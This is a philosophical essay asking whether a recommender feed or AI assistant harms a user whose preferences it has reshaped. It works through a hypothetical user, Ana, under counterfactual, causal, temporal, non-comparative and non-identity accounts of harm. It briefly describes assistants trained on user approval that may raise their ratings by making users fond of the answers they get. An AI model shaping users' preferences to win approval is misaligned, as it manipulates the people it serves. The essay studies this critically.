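# Can a system harm users whose preferences it shaped itself?

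## The question and the terms it needs

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks content or products for each user. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) lists uses including social media, news, music and video streaming, shopping and advertising. An assistant is a conversational AI system that answers questions, gives advice or keeps someone company. Both kinds of system respond to what people want and also change it, sometimes by design and often as a side effect. The term "preference shaping" covers any such change.

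It is hard to say whether shaping a person's preferences can harm her. People usually measure harm against what someone would otherwise have had, and someone whose preferences have changed may be getting plenty of what she now wants.

### Ana's case

Without a feed's influence, a hypothetical user named Ana values an evening of long articles at 7 and an evening of short clips at 3, so she reads articles. A feed changes her preferences until she values clips at 9 and articles at 4, and she watches clips.

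| | Evening of articles | Evening of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, left alone | 7 (what she does) | 3 |
| Ana, after the feed | 4 | 9 (what she does) |

If we score each evening by the preferences she has while living it, she is better off, with 9 instead of 7. Scoring both evenings by her old preferences, which the feed replaced, makes her worse off, with 3 instead of 7. Both comparisons are correct, and the table alone gives no reason to use one rather than the other.

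Philosophers have studied a similar case as a problem about choice. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. The conservation job fits her present values because it leaves her some room for self-direction. But she knows that people tend to absorb the values of their workplace, and that as a police officer she would probably come to value conformity more. The police job would then suit her new values very slightly better than the conservation job suits her present ones. Pettigrew asks which values she should consult. Aneri can foresee the change and refuse it, but Ana made no such decision, so her case raises a question about harm as well as prudence.

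### How a system changes what people want

The simplest mechanism is exposure. People seldom develop a taste for things they never meet, and a ranking largely fixes what they meet.

Habit also shapes preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people, after making a choice, often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. The effect occurs most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain, as preferences about an evening's entertainment plausibly are. Kanwal and Tran also cite studies of television, the internet and smartphones that find different attentional habits and different sensitivity to reward across media. They think it plausible that lasting changes in attention alter what people look for.

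Assistants can also influence users by choosing which information and options to mention and how to word them. In the classic experiments of Kahneman and Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its results as survival rates than when they read the same results as death rates. Users can also grow attached to assistants. Kanwal and Tran cite users who come to depend on AI therapists or AI romantic partners as their main source of support.

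Training can tie these mechanisms together. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) explains that commercial recommenders aim at behaviour, such as getting people to click, buy or stay longer. But preference and behaviour each cause the other. Suppose Ana, tired one Tuesday, taps a clip. The feed then ranks clips higher, so she watches more of them, gets used to them and begins to like them. Her next taps seem to confirm that she wanted clips all along. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Something similar can happen when developers train an assistant on its users' approval, since ratings rise both when the answers improve and when users grow fond of the sort of answer they get. How strong these effects are is a question for experiments and platform studies.

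### Preference, belief, behaviour

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Ana prefers articles to clips". A preference belongs to someone, ranks one thing against another, and concerns value, whereas a belief concerns matters of fact. Behaviour is what a person does, such as tapping, scrolling or closing the app.

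A feed can alter any of these, but only some alterations raise the puzzle. If Ana drops her favourite magazine because she learns that it invents quotations, her beliefs have changed but her taste for good reporting has not. Most people would call that learning. In the case described, though, the feed changes what she values.

She might also watch clips every night without preferring them. One tradition in economics would rule this out. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, so that whatever Ana picks is what she prefers, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy economists have largely not followed him that far. Franklin and colleagues also cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that observation alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and how rational she is; the observer has to add assumptions about what rational conduct looks like.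 A month of clips in the viewing log could therefore mean that Ana now values clips at 9, or that she still values them at 3 and cannot put the phone down. If she still values them at 3, she is worse off by every preference she has, which is an ordinary case of harm. The difficult case is the one in which her preferences really have changed.

### Welfare, and what the numbers measure

Welfare, or well-being, is what is ultimately good for a person. It concerns how well her life is going for her, as distinct from how morally good or admirable it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the term in this sense and sorts the main theories into three families. This classification comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and even *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, which argues against it, grants that it is now standard.

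Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, so Ana gains if her evenings have become more pleasant than they would have been. Desire theorists hold that welfare is the fulfilment of a person's desires. They have the most trouble with Ana because they must say whether her old desires count, her new ones, or both. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people beyond the pleasure or satisfaction they bring. On this view, Ana may be worse off at 9 than she was at 7 if the articles taught her something and the clips do not.

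The objective-list theorist can therefore find harm quickly, but has to tell Ana that something she neither wants nor enjoys is better for her than what she loves. Critics call this elitist, and defenders sometimes answer that an elitist theory can still be true.

Ana's numbers are compatible with all of these theories because they measure only how far an evening satisfies her preferences, and whether that amounts to welfare is part of the dispute. Each number also covers only a single evening. Stray and colleagues note that entertaining content may meet a short-term need while informative content brings benefits later, so Ana's life could go worse overall even if many evenings in a row score 9.

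Comparing Ana's values before and after the feed also assumes that they are on the same scale. Preferences by themselves give only a ranking. Decision theorists can build a scale from a person's preferences on which the gaps between options mean something, but its zero and unit are conventional, like those of the Celsius scale. If a function *u* represents someone's preferences, so does *a·u + b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. If we subtract 3 from both of Ana's values after the feed, clips fall to 6 and articles to 1. Her preferences are the same, since she still ranks clips above articles by the same margin. But 6 is less than 7, so her gain becomes a loss.

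Rescaling doesn't change comparisons within one set of preferences. On any scale, old Ana ranks articles over clips and new Ana ranks clips over articles. But comparing 9 with 7 requires a common zero and a common unit for Ana before and Ana after. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether such comparisons between selves make sense. One method he considers is the zero-one rule, which sets each self's best option at 1 and her worst at 0. With only two options, that rule puts Ana at 1 in both lives, so the two lives tie.

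Ana's case assumes a common scale for her satisfaction before and after the change. Dropping that assumption would help her complaint less than one might expect, because harm, as usually defined, requires a loss. If nobody can compare her satisfaction across the change, nobody can show by that measure that she has either gained or lost.

### The ordinary definition of harm

Carlson (2018) states that definition in its standard form: an event does someone overall harm exactly when, all things considered, she would have fared better without it. It does her overall good exactly when she would have fared worse without it. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. The baseline is the course of events in which the event does not occur. Rival accounts use a different baseline or make no comparison.

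Ana's baseline is 7 and her actual level is 9. She would not have been better off without the feed, so by this arithmetic the feed has not harmed her and has benefited her by 2.

In practice nobody can observe a baseline. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) makes this point about what travellers would have experienced had a recommender not intervened, and uses simulated travellers for that reason. Ana's problem would remain even if someone could see the alternative course of events in full, because she may not be better off in it. This can happen in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

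The user may be at least as satisfied as she would have been otherwise, as Ana is in the case described. In the alternative, she would have a pleasant evening with a long article, but her satisfaction would be 7 rather than 9. By this comparison, the feed also would not count as harming her if both scores were 7.

The unshaped person may be too different to count as the same self. A new taste in evening entertainment hardly makes Ana someone else. Years with a feed or a companion that remade her friendships, ambitions and convictions might come closer, if personal identity depends on psychological continuity. The contented reader at 7 would then be another person, and her being at 7 would not be a loss to Ana. *I Have Got a Personal Non-identity Problem* (2020) raises a similar worry about conduct towards one's own future self. It argues that if the later self is a numerically different person,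 it is doubtful whether self-destructive behaviour harms anyone, though it might seem to harm someone else. The doubt comes from the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how an act can harm someone who would not have existed without it. Economists who model one person as several selves face a related difficulty in deciding which self has authority. Mitrouchev and Buonomo argue that an account of what it takes for a person to persist through time can inform the answer.

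Ana might also have turned towards clips without this feed, because of a competitor's feed, her friends or an advertising campaign. Removing the feed would then leave her preferences the same. The definition as stated would let two companies each escape blame by pointing at the other, which seems absurd. Milder versions of the problem are common. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that people's priorities change with age, circumstances and even hunger, so Ana would not have stayed at 7 and 3 for life even if every company had left her alone.

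Scoring by Ana's old preferences solves only one of these problems, which shows that they are separate. Although Ana is satisfied, she scores 3 against a baseline of 7, so the feed has harmed her. But the competitor would also have left her watching clips, and compared with that outcome she scores 3 against 3 and has lost nothing. Using her old preferences also doesn't help if the reader who scores 7 is a different person.

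### Why the answer matters

Suppose the feed has only clips to offer. The most satisfaction it can give Ana with her original preferences is 3. After changing her preferences, it gives her 9. If we judge the feed only by her satisfaction and ignore how it achieved this, then changing Ana was the best thing it could have done, and it counts as harmless because it made her want what it already had. Franklin and colleagues make a similar point about attempts to build AI that maximises the fulfilment of human preferences. They argue that the aim is futile unless designers acknowledge that the system can change those preferences.

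Asking Ana may not settle it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for government nudges, under which a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers would judge it legitimate. L. A. Paul and Sunstein worry that a nudge can change someone's values and so produce the approval that seems to justify it. Ana, at 9, may well be grateful, but her gratitude may likewise result from the change in her preferences.

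The question also matters for law. Article 5 of the European Union's draft AI Act of 2021, which Franklin and colleagues discuss, prohibited subliminal techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The Act as adopted in 2024 keeps a harm condition. If no one can harm a user who ends up satisfied, such a rule doesn't protect her for her own sake.

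A company might still wrong Ana without harming her, for instance by deceiving her or influencing her without her awareness. But those charges depend on the company's method, and they may not apply if the feed ranked its clips openly and Ana tapped them of her own accord. Her main remaining complaint would then be that the feed harmed her.

Changing what people want, though, does not necessarily harm them. Parents, teachers and public-health campaigns all do it, and Kanwal and Tran note that many institutions regard it as part of their job. Suppose a student would, if left alone, value clips at 7 and articles at 3, but her literature course leads her to value articles at 9 and clips at 4. Her numbers are the same as Ana's, with clips and articles swapped. Anyone who thinks the feed harmed Ana but the course did not harm the student therefore needs a reason other than the numbers.

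## Arguments about what harm requires

If the feed harmed Ana but the literature course did not harm the student, the definition of harm might explain the difference. Some philosophers define harm as making a person worse off than she would otherwise have been, or than she was before. Others define it as putting her in a bad state, or causing her to lose something.

### Worse off than she would have been

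*Harm* (Hanna 2015) defines the baseline of the counterfactual comparative account more precisely. Of all the possible worlds where the event does not occur, the baseline is the one most like the actual world. For Ana, that is a world where she reads articles, so the feed still has not harmed her if harm is measured by satisfaction (9 with the feed, 7 with articles), but it still has harmed her if harm is measured by her original values (3 with the feed, 7 with articles).

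The account does not determine which of these results is correct, because it takes the meaning of "better off" from a separate theory of welfare. Before applying it, a desire theorist would have to decide whether a desire counts when a system created it. The account also does not distinguish Ana's case from the student's, since the same arithmetic gives the literature course a benefit of 2 by one measure and a harm of 4 by the other.

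The counterfactual account also seems to count too many things as harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a man who considers giving his friend a set of golf clubs but keeps them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that the man harmed him. If that is right, a feed that doesn't change Ana's tastes but overlooks an article worth 8 to her also harms her, and every recommender that does less than the best it could for its users harms them. Some defenders accept that failing to benefit people can harm them. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, think the golf-club case is unclear and that the reasonable response may be to suspend judgment.

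### When a rival would have done the same

A second objection, which matters more for Ana, concerns the competitor that would have retrained her anyway. Her evenings have gone from 7 to 3 by her original values, yet the account implies that neither company harmed her.

Philosophers use the term preemption for cases where one cause produces an effect before another cause can produce the same effect. In an example Beckers and colleagues take from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him anyway. The heart attack surely harmed him, even though he would have died without it. Beckers and colleagues point out that such cases long ago defeated the simple counterfactual theory of causation, and that theorists have since found ways to handle them. Beckers and colleagues use one of those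 solutions in their definition of harm.

To apply the repair to Ana, let *F* be 1 if the first feed retrains her and 0 if it does not, and define *R* the same way for the rival. The rival acts only if the first feed does not, so *R* = 1 − *F*. Ana watches clips if either variable is 1, and otherwise reads articles. In fact, *F* is 1 and *R* is 0. To test whether the first feed caused her to watch clips, we switch *F* to 0, and we may hold other variables at their actual values. If we hold *R* at 0, Ana reads articles. The first feed therefore caused her to watch clips rather than read articles, even though she would have watched clips without it.

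The definition of harm adds two requirements to this test. Let *u* be a utility function, *d* a default utility, and *o* the actual outcome. An event harms someone if, for some alternative event and some outcome *o′*:

- H1: *u(o) < d*.
- H2: the event, rather than the alternative, causes *o* rather than *o′*, and *u(o) < u(o′)*.

The harm is "strict" if a third condition also holds:

- H3: *u(o) ≤ u(o″)*, where *o″* is the outcome that the alternative would really have led to, with nothing held fixed.

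By Ana's original values, *u* is 3 for the clips and 7 for the articles. (Beckers and colleagues scale utilities from 0 to 1, but dividing these values by ten would not change the result.) H2 holds because 3 is less than 7, and H3 holds because the rival would also have left her at 3. H1 holds for any default above 3, so with a default of 7 the first feed has strictly harmed her. If the rival would have left her with evenings worth only 1, H3 would fail. The first company would still have harmed Ana, but it could argue that it had spared her something worse.

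If we score by satisfaction instead, the actual outcome is worth 9 and the alternative 7, so H2 fails, and raising the default does not help. The repair deals with the rival but does not solve the original puzzle. Beckers and colleagues do not require a particular utility function. They usually use the affected person's own, but suggest that the parent's may be the right one for judging whether a parent harms a child by withholding ice cream. Anyone who claims that harm has occurred has to justify the choice of both utility function and default.

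Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure how much harm an action does. For finitely many outcomes their formula is:

*h* = Σ P(*y′* under *ā* | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max{0, U(*ā*, *x*, *y′*) − U(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

Here *a* is the action taken, *x* the context, *y* the actual outcome, U the user's utility and *ā* a default action. The sum runs over the outcomes *y′* that the default might have produced, each weighted by how likely it is given what actually happened. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the user would have done better under the default. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

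Without a rival, and with "no retraining" as the default, the harm to Ana by her original values is max{0, 7 − 3}, or 4. By satisfaction, the harm is max{0, 7 − 9}, or 0, and she benefits by 2. With the rival, the harm by her original values drops to max{0, 3 − 3}, or 0, which is the preemption problem again. Richens and colleagues handle it by measuring harm along chosen causal paths. In their example, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. The theft affects Bob both directly and by stopping Eve. If we ignore the path through Eve, Alice has done him direct harm. Likewise, if we ignore the path through the rival, the direct harm to Ana is 4, while her total harm, which counts both paths, is 0.

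Beckers and colleagues object that the freedom to choose paths lets a modeller tailor the answer. Richens and colleagues reply that the choice is unavoidable because two cases can have the same causal structure but call for different answers. For example, a thief who takes one dollar from Bob harms him, even if the theft prevents another thief from taking two. But a distant onlooker who shoots Bob dead to spare him death by torture intuitively does not harm him.

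Richens and colleagues also argue that the rival definition counts some acts as harmful when they are not. Suppose an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. If we hold the second sharpshooter's inaction fixed, the rescue succeeds, so the rival definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. In their view, he only failed to help. The two methods agree in Ana's case, provided her complaint is about what the first company did to her directly.

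### Choosing the default

Both definitions now depend on a default that neither specifies. Beckers and colleagues show why the default matters using the example of a diner who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters rely on tips, the default is that the waiter receives one, so the diner has harmed him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the diner has not harmed him, even though the causal structure and the utilities can be the same. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about defaults, and regard this flexibility as an advantage.

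Whether the feed has harmed Ana depends on what people may expect from companies. If they may expect companies to leave their tastes alone, her default is 7 and the feed has harmed her by her original values. But if nearly every app retrains its users, 3 may be all she can expect, in which case H1 fails and there is no harm. A default taken from common practice falls as the practice spreads, so companies could make retraining harmless by all doing it.

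The formula of Richens and colleagues has a similar weakness if the default is the industry's standard ranking and Ana's feed used that ranking, because an action compared with itself does no harm. They reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be normal or approved conduct. When a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to the drug, the natural comparison is with no treatment. By the same reasoning, Ana's feed should be compared with one that leaves her tastes alone, however rare such feeds are. Engineers who build a baseline into an algorithm also have to choose what to compare against.

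A default could also separate Ana from the student, but only if we write into the defaults the difference we wanted the definition to explain. By the student's original values, her evenings have also gone from 7 to 3. If we expect schools to shape taste, we might set her default at 3 and Ana's at 7, and then only the feed has done harm.

Some philosophers conclude that whether an act is harmful always depends on a comparison set by the context. Johansson and Risberg object that harm is unlike tallness. A man may be tall among his colleagues and not among basketball players, but a mosquito bite is harmful even when people are talking about deaths. They also doubt that a duty not to harm could guide anyone if the same act were harmful in one conversation and harmless in the next. *Some Acts Really Harm* likewise defends the standard account against the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who holds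 the contextual view. Richens and colleagues liken asking whether an act was harmful to asking whether a treatment was effective, since both questions need a baseline. The mosquito bite does not refute them, because everyone can supply its baseline without thinking, whereas people disagree about the baseline in Ana's case.

### Worse off than before

The temporal account uses a person's own past as the baseline, so nobody has to choose one. As Johansson and Risberg state it, an event is harmful if and only if it causes someone to be worse off than she was before it occurred. Ana's evenings scored 7 before the feed. They now score 9 by her satisfaction and 3 by her original values, so on this account the feed again harms her by the second measure but not by the first. But what a competitor would have done no longer matters, because it doesn't change her past.

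The temporal account has trouble with people who would otherwise have improved. Johansson and Risberg describe a boy recovering from a long illness whose mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He is as well off afterwards as before, so on the temporal account she has not harmed him, which is hard to believe. A feed could do something similar to a teenager who is just beginning to enjoy long books by keeping her tastes from developing further.

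Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends the temporal comparison by separating harm, which a person suffers, from harming, which someone does to her. Unruh then counts both the loss of well-being and the presence of ill-being as harm. The boy's chronic symptoms are plausibly ill-being, so he suffers harm although he has lost nothing. The account gives less support to the claim that the teenager is harmed. If she is content with her clips, she has neither lost well-being nor fallen into ill-being, even though the feed kept her from growing as she otherwise would have.

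### In a bad state

On non-comparative accounts, an event harms someone if and only if it causes her to be in a bad state, and the badness of that state does not depend on a comparison with another state she would or could have been in. Gardner gives this standard formulation in *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* before criticising it.

Seana Shiffrin, who defended a view of this kind in 1999, thought that comparative views could not explain why harming people is so much more serious than failing to benefit them. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, a comparative view implies that someone left at 421 units of utility instead of 422 is harmed, and that someone raised from −5 to 0 benefits. Shiffrin asks why a decrease in well-being should matter more than an increase. In a passage Gardner quotes, she instead describes harms as conditions that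 produce a significant conflict between a person's will and her experience, her wider life or her circumstances.

Ana has no such conflict, because she wants clips and gets them. If the feed had served her clips while she still had her old tastes, she would have spent her evenings on something she didn't want. The feed avoided that conflict by changing her tastes. On this definition, a system can avoid harming people by changing what they want until it matches what they get.

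Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, relies on a list instead. Causing someone pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity harms her, even if she would not have been better off otherwise. Harman offers this as a sufficient condition for harm, not a complete definition. By this condition, a surgeon who removes a swollen appendix harms the patient by cutting her open, but acts permissibly because she would otherwise suffer more and die. So a harm can coexist with a larger benefit, and Ana's 9 would not by itself rule out that the feed harmed her. Harman adds that a greater benefit does not excuse a harm when the same benefit was available without the harm.

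However, nothing in the case as described puts Ana in a state on Harman's list. Something else would have to be wrong with her evenings for her to be harmed on either philosopher's account.

One candidate for harm is compulsion. Ana may love clips and still be watching them at two in the morning on nights when she had decided to sleep. This is the kind of conflict between will and experience that Shiffrin describes, and it can exist even if her 9 is real.

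Another possible harm is that the user loses concentration and can no longer follow a long argument. Harman judges bad bodily states against the normal, healthy condition of the species, so a severe loss could plausibly count as damage, but a drop from exceptional to ordinary concentration would not. Gardner makes the same point about a brilliant physicist whose stroke leaves him with average abilities. The stroke clearly harms him, even though average abilities are not a bad state for a human being.

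Isolation is harder to classify. Harman counts trauma and deep emotional problems as harms even without physical injury, and serious loneliness looks similar. But if Ana has stopped seeing her friends and doesn't mind, her state is bad only on a theory that friendship is good for people whether or not they want it.

Gardner's strongest example against the whole approach is a surgeon who gives a blind man dim vision. Dim vision is a bad state and the surgeon caused it, but nobody would say that the surgeon harmed him. In later work, Harman replies by distinguishing general bad states from particular ones, and says that causing a particular bad state need not be harming. Gardner finds this unsatisfying because nobody has said how to tell the two apart. The objection is weaker in Ana's case because the surgeon's patient was worse off before the operation. If Ana could concentrate perfectly well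 until the feed retrained her, the feed was not partly repairing an earlier defect.

### Losing something good

Matthew Hanser's event-based account treats harm as something that happens to a person rather than a state she ends up in. In the version that Richens and colleagues quote, someone suffers a level-1 harm if and only if she loses some quantity of a basic good. She suffers a level-2 harm if something prevents her from receiving a level-1 benefit, and so on for higher levels. On this account, the physicist is harmed because he has lost much of an important ability, even though what remains is normal.

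If concentration is a basic good, Ana is harmed when hers declines, even if it is still good by other people's standards. If knowledge is also a basic good, missing the knowledge she would have gained from the articles could be a level-2 harm. But that requires the system to have prevented her from gaining it, and she would have missed the same articles under the rival's feed. It is harder to say whether the change in her tastes is a harm. She now enjoys articles less (4 instead of 7) and clips much more (9 instead of 3). If the capacity to enjoy things is what matters, she has gained at least as much as she has lost.

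Richens and colleagues object that Hanser's account cannot attribute a harm to a cause. Someone whose investments fall in value has lost money whether the market or a careless assistant was responsible. That is true, but a defender can use the account to identify what Ana lost and a causal test, such as the one Beckers and colleagues use, to identify who caused the loss. It is harder to say which goods are basic. A defender who lists concentration and knowledge, but not the enjoyment of clips, has taken a side in the dispute between objective-list theories of welfare and their critics.

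Both this account and the non-comparative one can distinguish Ana's case from the student's if the feed and the course affect them differently. A literature course does not normally weaken concentration or make people read against their will. If the feed has no such effects either, neither account gives a reason to treat the two cases differently.

### Doing without the concept

Bradley thinks the search for an account of harm is misguided. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, notes that Bradley considers the counterfactual account the most plausible one available but still judges it fatally flawed, because of cases like the golf clubs and the cannonball. He proposes, in a phrase Johansson and Risberg quote, that harm should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. He also suspects that moral judgment distorts our judgments of harm,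 because people more readily call an act harmful if they already think it wrong. That might explain why the feed seems to harm Ana but the course does not seem to harm the student, since people approve of teachers and distrust companies that want their attention.

Johansson and Risberg reply that the failure of existing accounts does not show that the concept is a jumble. Some of Bradley's counterexamples are cases where an account implies too much harm, and a looser, more disjunctive concept would imply even more. If moral disapproval does distort some of our judgments, a theorist can set those judgments aside and keep the concept. On their own account, an event harms someone if and only if it adversely affects her well-being. They admit that this is less informative than competing accounts, and they consider it a virtue that it leaves unclear cases unclear. Ana's case remains unclear, since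 whether the feed adversely affected her well-being is as disputable as whether it harmed her.

Lawmakers are unlikely to take Bradley's advice soon, since Beckers and colleagues count over 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the draft of the European AI Act. Giving up the word would not remove the puzzle either. We could still ask whether the feed is making Ana's life worse, and we would have to decide whether to judge her life by her old values or her new ones. We could also ask whether the company wronged her without harming her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* discusses that question for people who owe their existence to the act that may have wronged them.

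| Account | Verdict on Ana | If a rival would have retrained her anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative | No harm by satisfaction (9 against 7); harm by her original values (3 against 7) | No harm by either measure |
| Causal, Beckers and colleagues | No harm by satisfaction; harm by her original values if the default is above 3 | Same |
| Causal, Richens and colleagues, with no retraining as the default | No harm by satisfaction; harm of 4 by her original values | By her original values, direct harm of 4 and total harm of 0 |
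| Temporal | No harm by satisfaction (9 against 7); harm by her original values (3 against 7) | Same |
| Non-comparative, Shiffrin | No harm, unless her viewing conflicts with her will | Same |
| Non-comparative, Harman | No harm shown, unless clips bring something like serious loneliness or impaired concentration | Same |
| Event-based, Hanser | Harm if she has lost a basic good, such as concentration, or missed gaining one, such as knowledge | Same for losses; doubtful for missed gains |
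| Adverse effect on well-being, Johansson and Risberg | Unclear | Unclear |

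## Arguments from the non-identity problem

Comparing Ana's 9 with the 7 she would otherwise have had assumes that the same person would have had both. Derek Parfit showed how that assumption fails when an act helps determine who exists. The same difficulty might arise within a single life if a system could change someone so deeply that it in effect created a new person. It would be hard for the new person to complain that the system had harmed her, because she would not have existed without it.

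### Parfit's problem

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Parfit describes a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Her advisers tell her that waiting would be better for the child, because as an adult she could give him a better start in life. She goes ahead. The boy gets a poor start, though his life is worth living.

The advice sounds right, but it is false. If the girl had waited several years, a different egg and a different sperm would have met, and her child would have been someone else. This boy would never have existed. Her decision was therefore worse for him only if existing is worse for him than never existing, and with a life worth living it is not. Most people still think she should have waited. Leaving aside any effects on the girl herself and on others, three claims conflict:

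1. An act is wrong only if it is worse for someone.
2. The girl's act is worse for no one.
3. The girl's act is wrong.

Very small causes can determine who exists. Parfit remarks that the British miners' strike of 1974 ended television broadcasts an hour early, which affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. David Velleman applies the point to wasted resources in *Persons in Prospect*. If people today lowered their thermostats and took fewer showers, different couplings would follow, and the people who will run short of resources in the twenty-second century would never exist.

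### The same argument within one life

Andersen's *I Have Got a Personal Non-identity Problem* responds to one defence of laws against reckless behaviour. John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others, which makes it hard to justify forcing a motorcyclist to wear a helmet for his own good. Some philosophers reply that a bad enough accident turns the rider into a different person, so riding without a helmet can harm someone else.

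Viganò (2023), in *How should we treat our future selves?*, recounts the example that Andersen takes from the economist Marc Fleurbaey. Bert rides without a helmet, crashes, and becomes numerically different from the man who set out. "Numerically different" means that there are two people, as opposed to one person who has changed a great deal. Andersen's argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that post-accident Bert is numerically different from the rider.
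2. If the rider had worn a helmet, post-accident Bert would never have existed.
3. Post-accident Bert's life is worth living, despite his injuries.
4. So he is not worse off than he would otherwise have been.
5. An act harms someone only if it leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been.
6. So the rider did not harm him.

Defenders of helmet laws relied on a change of person to count self-harm as harm to others, but that change also means the later person isn't harmed. They also can't easily deny step 3. Andersen thinks that disability or debt would rarely make a life not worth living.

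Step 1 is only a supposition. Andersen does not claim that people ever change identity in this way, and doubts that Bert does. The conclusion is only that if a reckless choice did produce a new person with a life worth living, nobody could object that the choice harmed that person.

Other philosophers have found the same structure elsewhere, including Nilanjan Das and L. A. Paul (2020) in choices that transform the chooser. Rabenberg (2021), in *Prenatal Injury and the Nonidentity Problem*, argues that, on certain prominent views of identity and prudence, the problem or one very like it can arise after conception. Blackshaw uses a similar result to argue for accounts that fix identity at conception over psychological accounts. On psychological accounts, nobody exists until some months after conception, so an injury before then might determine who comes to exist, and the injured person could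 not say that she would have been better off without it. One could likewise treat Andersen's conclusion as a reason to doubt that accidents or feeds create new people.

### Is she still Ana?

Suppose the feed created a new person. The later Ana would owe her existence to it, and with her evenings at 9 she would hardly call her life not worth living. By Andersen's reasoning, the feed would not have harmed her. The earlier Ana's preferences would not help her case, because they would have belonged to somebody else.

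On ordinary views of identity, though, Ana is the same person throughout. She has the same body, memories, family and job, and nearly all the same beliefs. Even writers who take shifting identity seriously set a demanding threshold for it. Terry Kogan argued in 1976 that a present act threatens another self only when it risks trauma so serious that the later self would reject past plans for life. Allen Buchanan has pointed out that when psychological continuity breaks down completely, the cause is often neurological damage so severe that what remains is arguably not a person at all. A new taste in evening entertainment is a far smaller change than either of these. So the same woman has 9 and would have had 7, and the dispute is still about whose preferences should supply the numbers.

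Andersen's argument needs a numerically different person, and a new outlook does not supply one. Talk of becoming "a new person" can obscure this. In *Who Will I Become?* (2020), L. A. Paul describes life-changing experiences, such as having a child, as replacing one's current self with a different one. Crone (2020), in *Personal identity, transformative experiences, and the future self*, distinguishes two notions of identity that such talk can conflate. A new mother may see the world so differently that she is a new kind of person, but she still owns her old flat and owes her student loan. Gubler, in *Self-transformation and the Varieties of Prudence*, likewise accuses Das and Paul of equivocating, and suggests that caring for one's self and caring for the person one is may be distinct forms of prudence.

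The problem partly returns if identity, or whatever matters about it, comes in degrees. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, observes that most people seem to believe any future person must be either them or someone else. He came to defend a different view, Reductionism, on which a person's survival consists in more particular facts, such as memories, intentions and traits that carry over, to varying degrees, from one time to another. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers a child who bears a burden now so that he will benefit as an adult. People would normally say that the benefit compensates him. A Reductionist may say that it compensates him only partly, because so little connects the child to the adult.

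Ana's new evenings probably do not put her in that position, though years with an assistant that changed most of her life might. Let *c* be the share of a later self's satisfaction that counts as a gain for the earlier self, where 1 means the two are fully connected and 0 means they are strangers. If Ana would have stayed fully connected to her earlier self without the system, her later evenings would have counted for 7. With the system they count for 9*c*, which is less than 7 if *c* is below about 0.78. But people change anyway, so her connection might have fallen to 0.9 without the system. Her evenings would then have counted for 6.3, and she would lose only if the system took *c* below 0.7.

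Parfit gives no such formula, and this one requires satisfaction to have a real zero point, which preferences alone do not provide. Still, the formula has an odd implication for partial shifts. As the connection between the earlier and later selves weakens, the later self has less reason to complain that she would have been better off otherwise, because the alternative was less fully hers. Yet the earlier self has more reason to complain, because the satisfaction goes to someone less closely connected to her.

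However, reductionism does not simply favour the earlier self. Parfit argues that if personal identity is a shallower fact than people suppose, it may also matter less who receives a benefit. A utilitarian could then say that 9 is better than 7, whether old Ana or new Ana has it.

### The self who disappears

Suppose now that the break is complete and the reader no longer exists. Parfit's argument applies to complaints from people whom an action brings into existence, not from people whose existence it ends. The reader existed before the feed and would have gone on having evenings at 7 without it. If the feed replaced her, she has lost all of those evenings, and someone else is having the evenings at 9.

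On the counterfactual comparative account, replacing the reader with a new person would be a grave harm to her, as death usually is, because her life would have contained more good if it had gone on. The account compares a longer life with a shorter one, so it doesn't require a judgment about how well off she is while she does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that David Heyd denies that anyone can coherently compare a person's existing with her never existing, but his objection does not apply to the reader, because she did exist. A company would therefore be unwise to answer a complaint about Ana's evenings by claiming that its feed had made a new person, since it would be admitting to something close to killing her.

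One objection is that people change profoundly without dying, through adolescence, parenthood or religious conversion. If replacement is like death, each of these changes should leave a victim, yet nobody mourns a toddler who has grown up as though the child had died. A Reductionist can answer that something is lost each time, though usually only in part and usually for the sake of a later life that is worth it. It seems simpler to say that the toddler became the adult, in which case Ana has also survived the changes her feed caused.

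### Comparing lives impersonally

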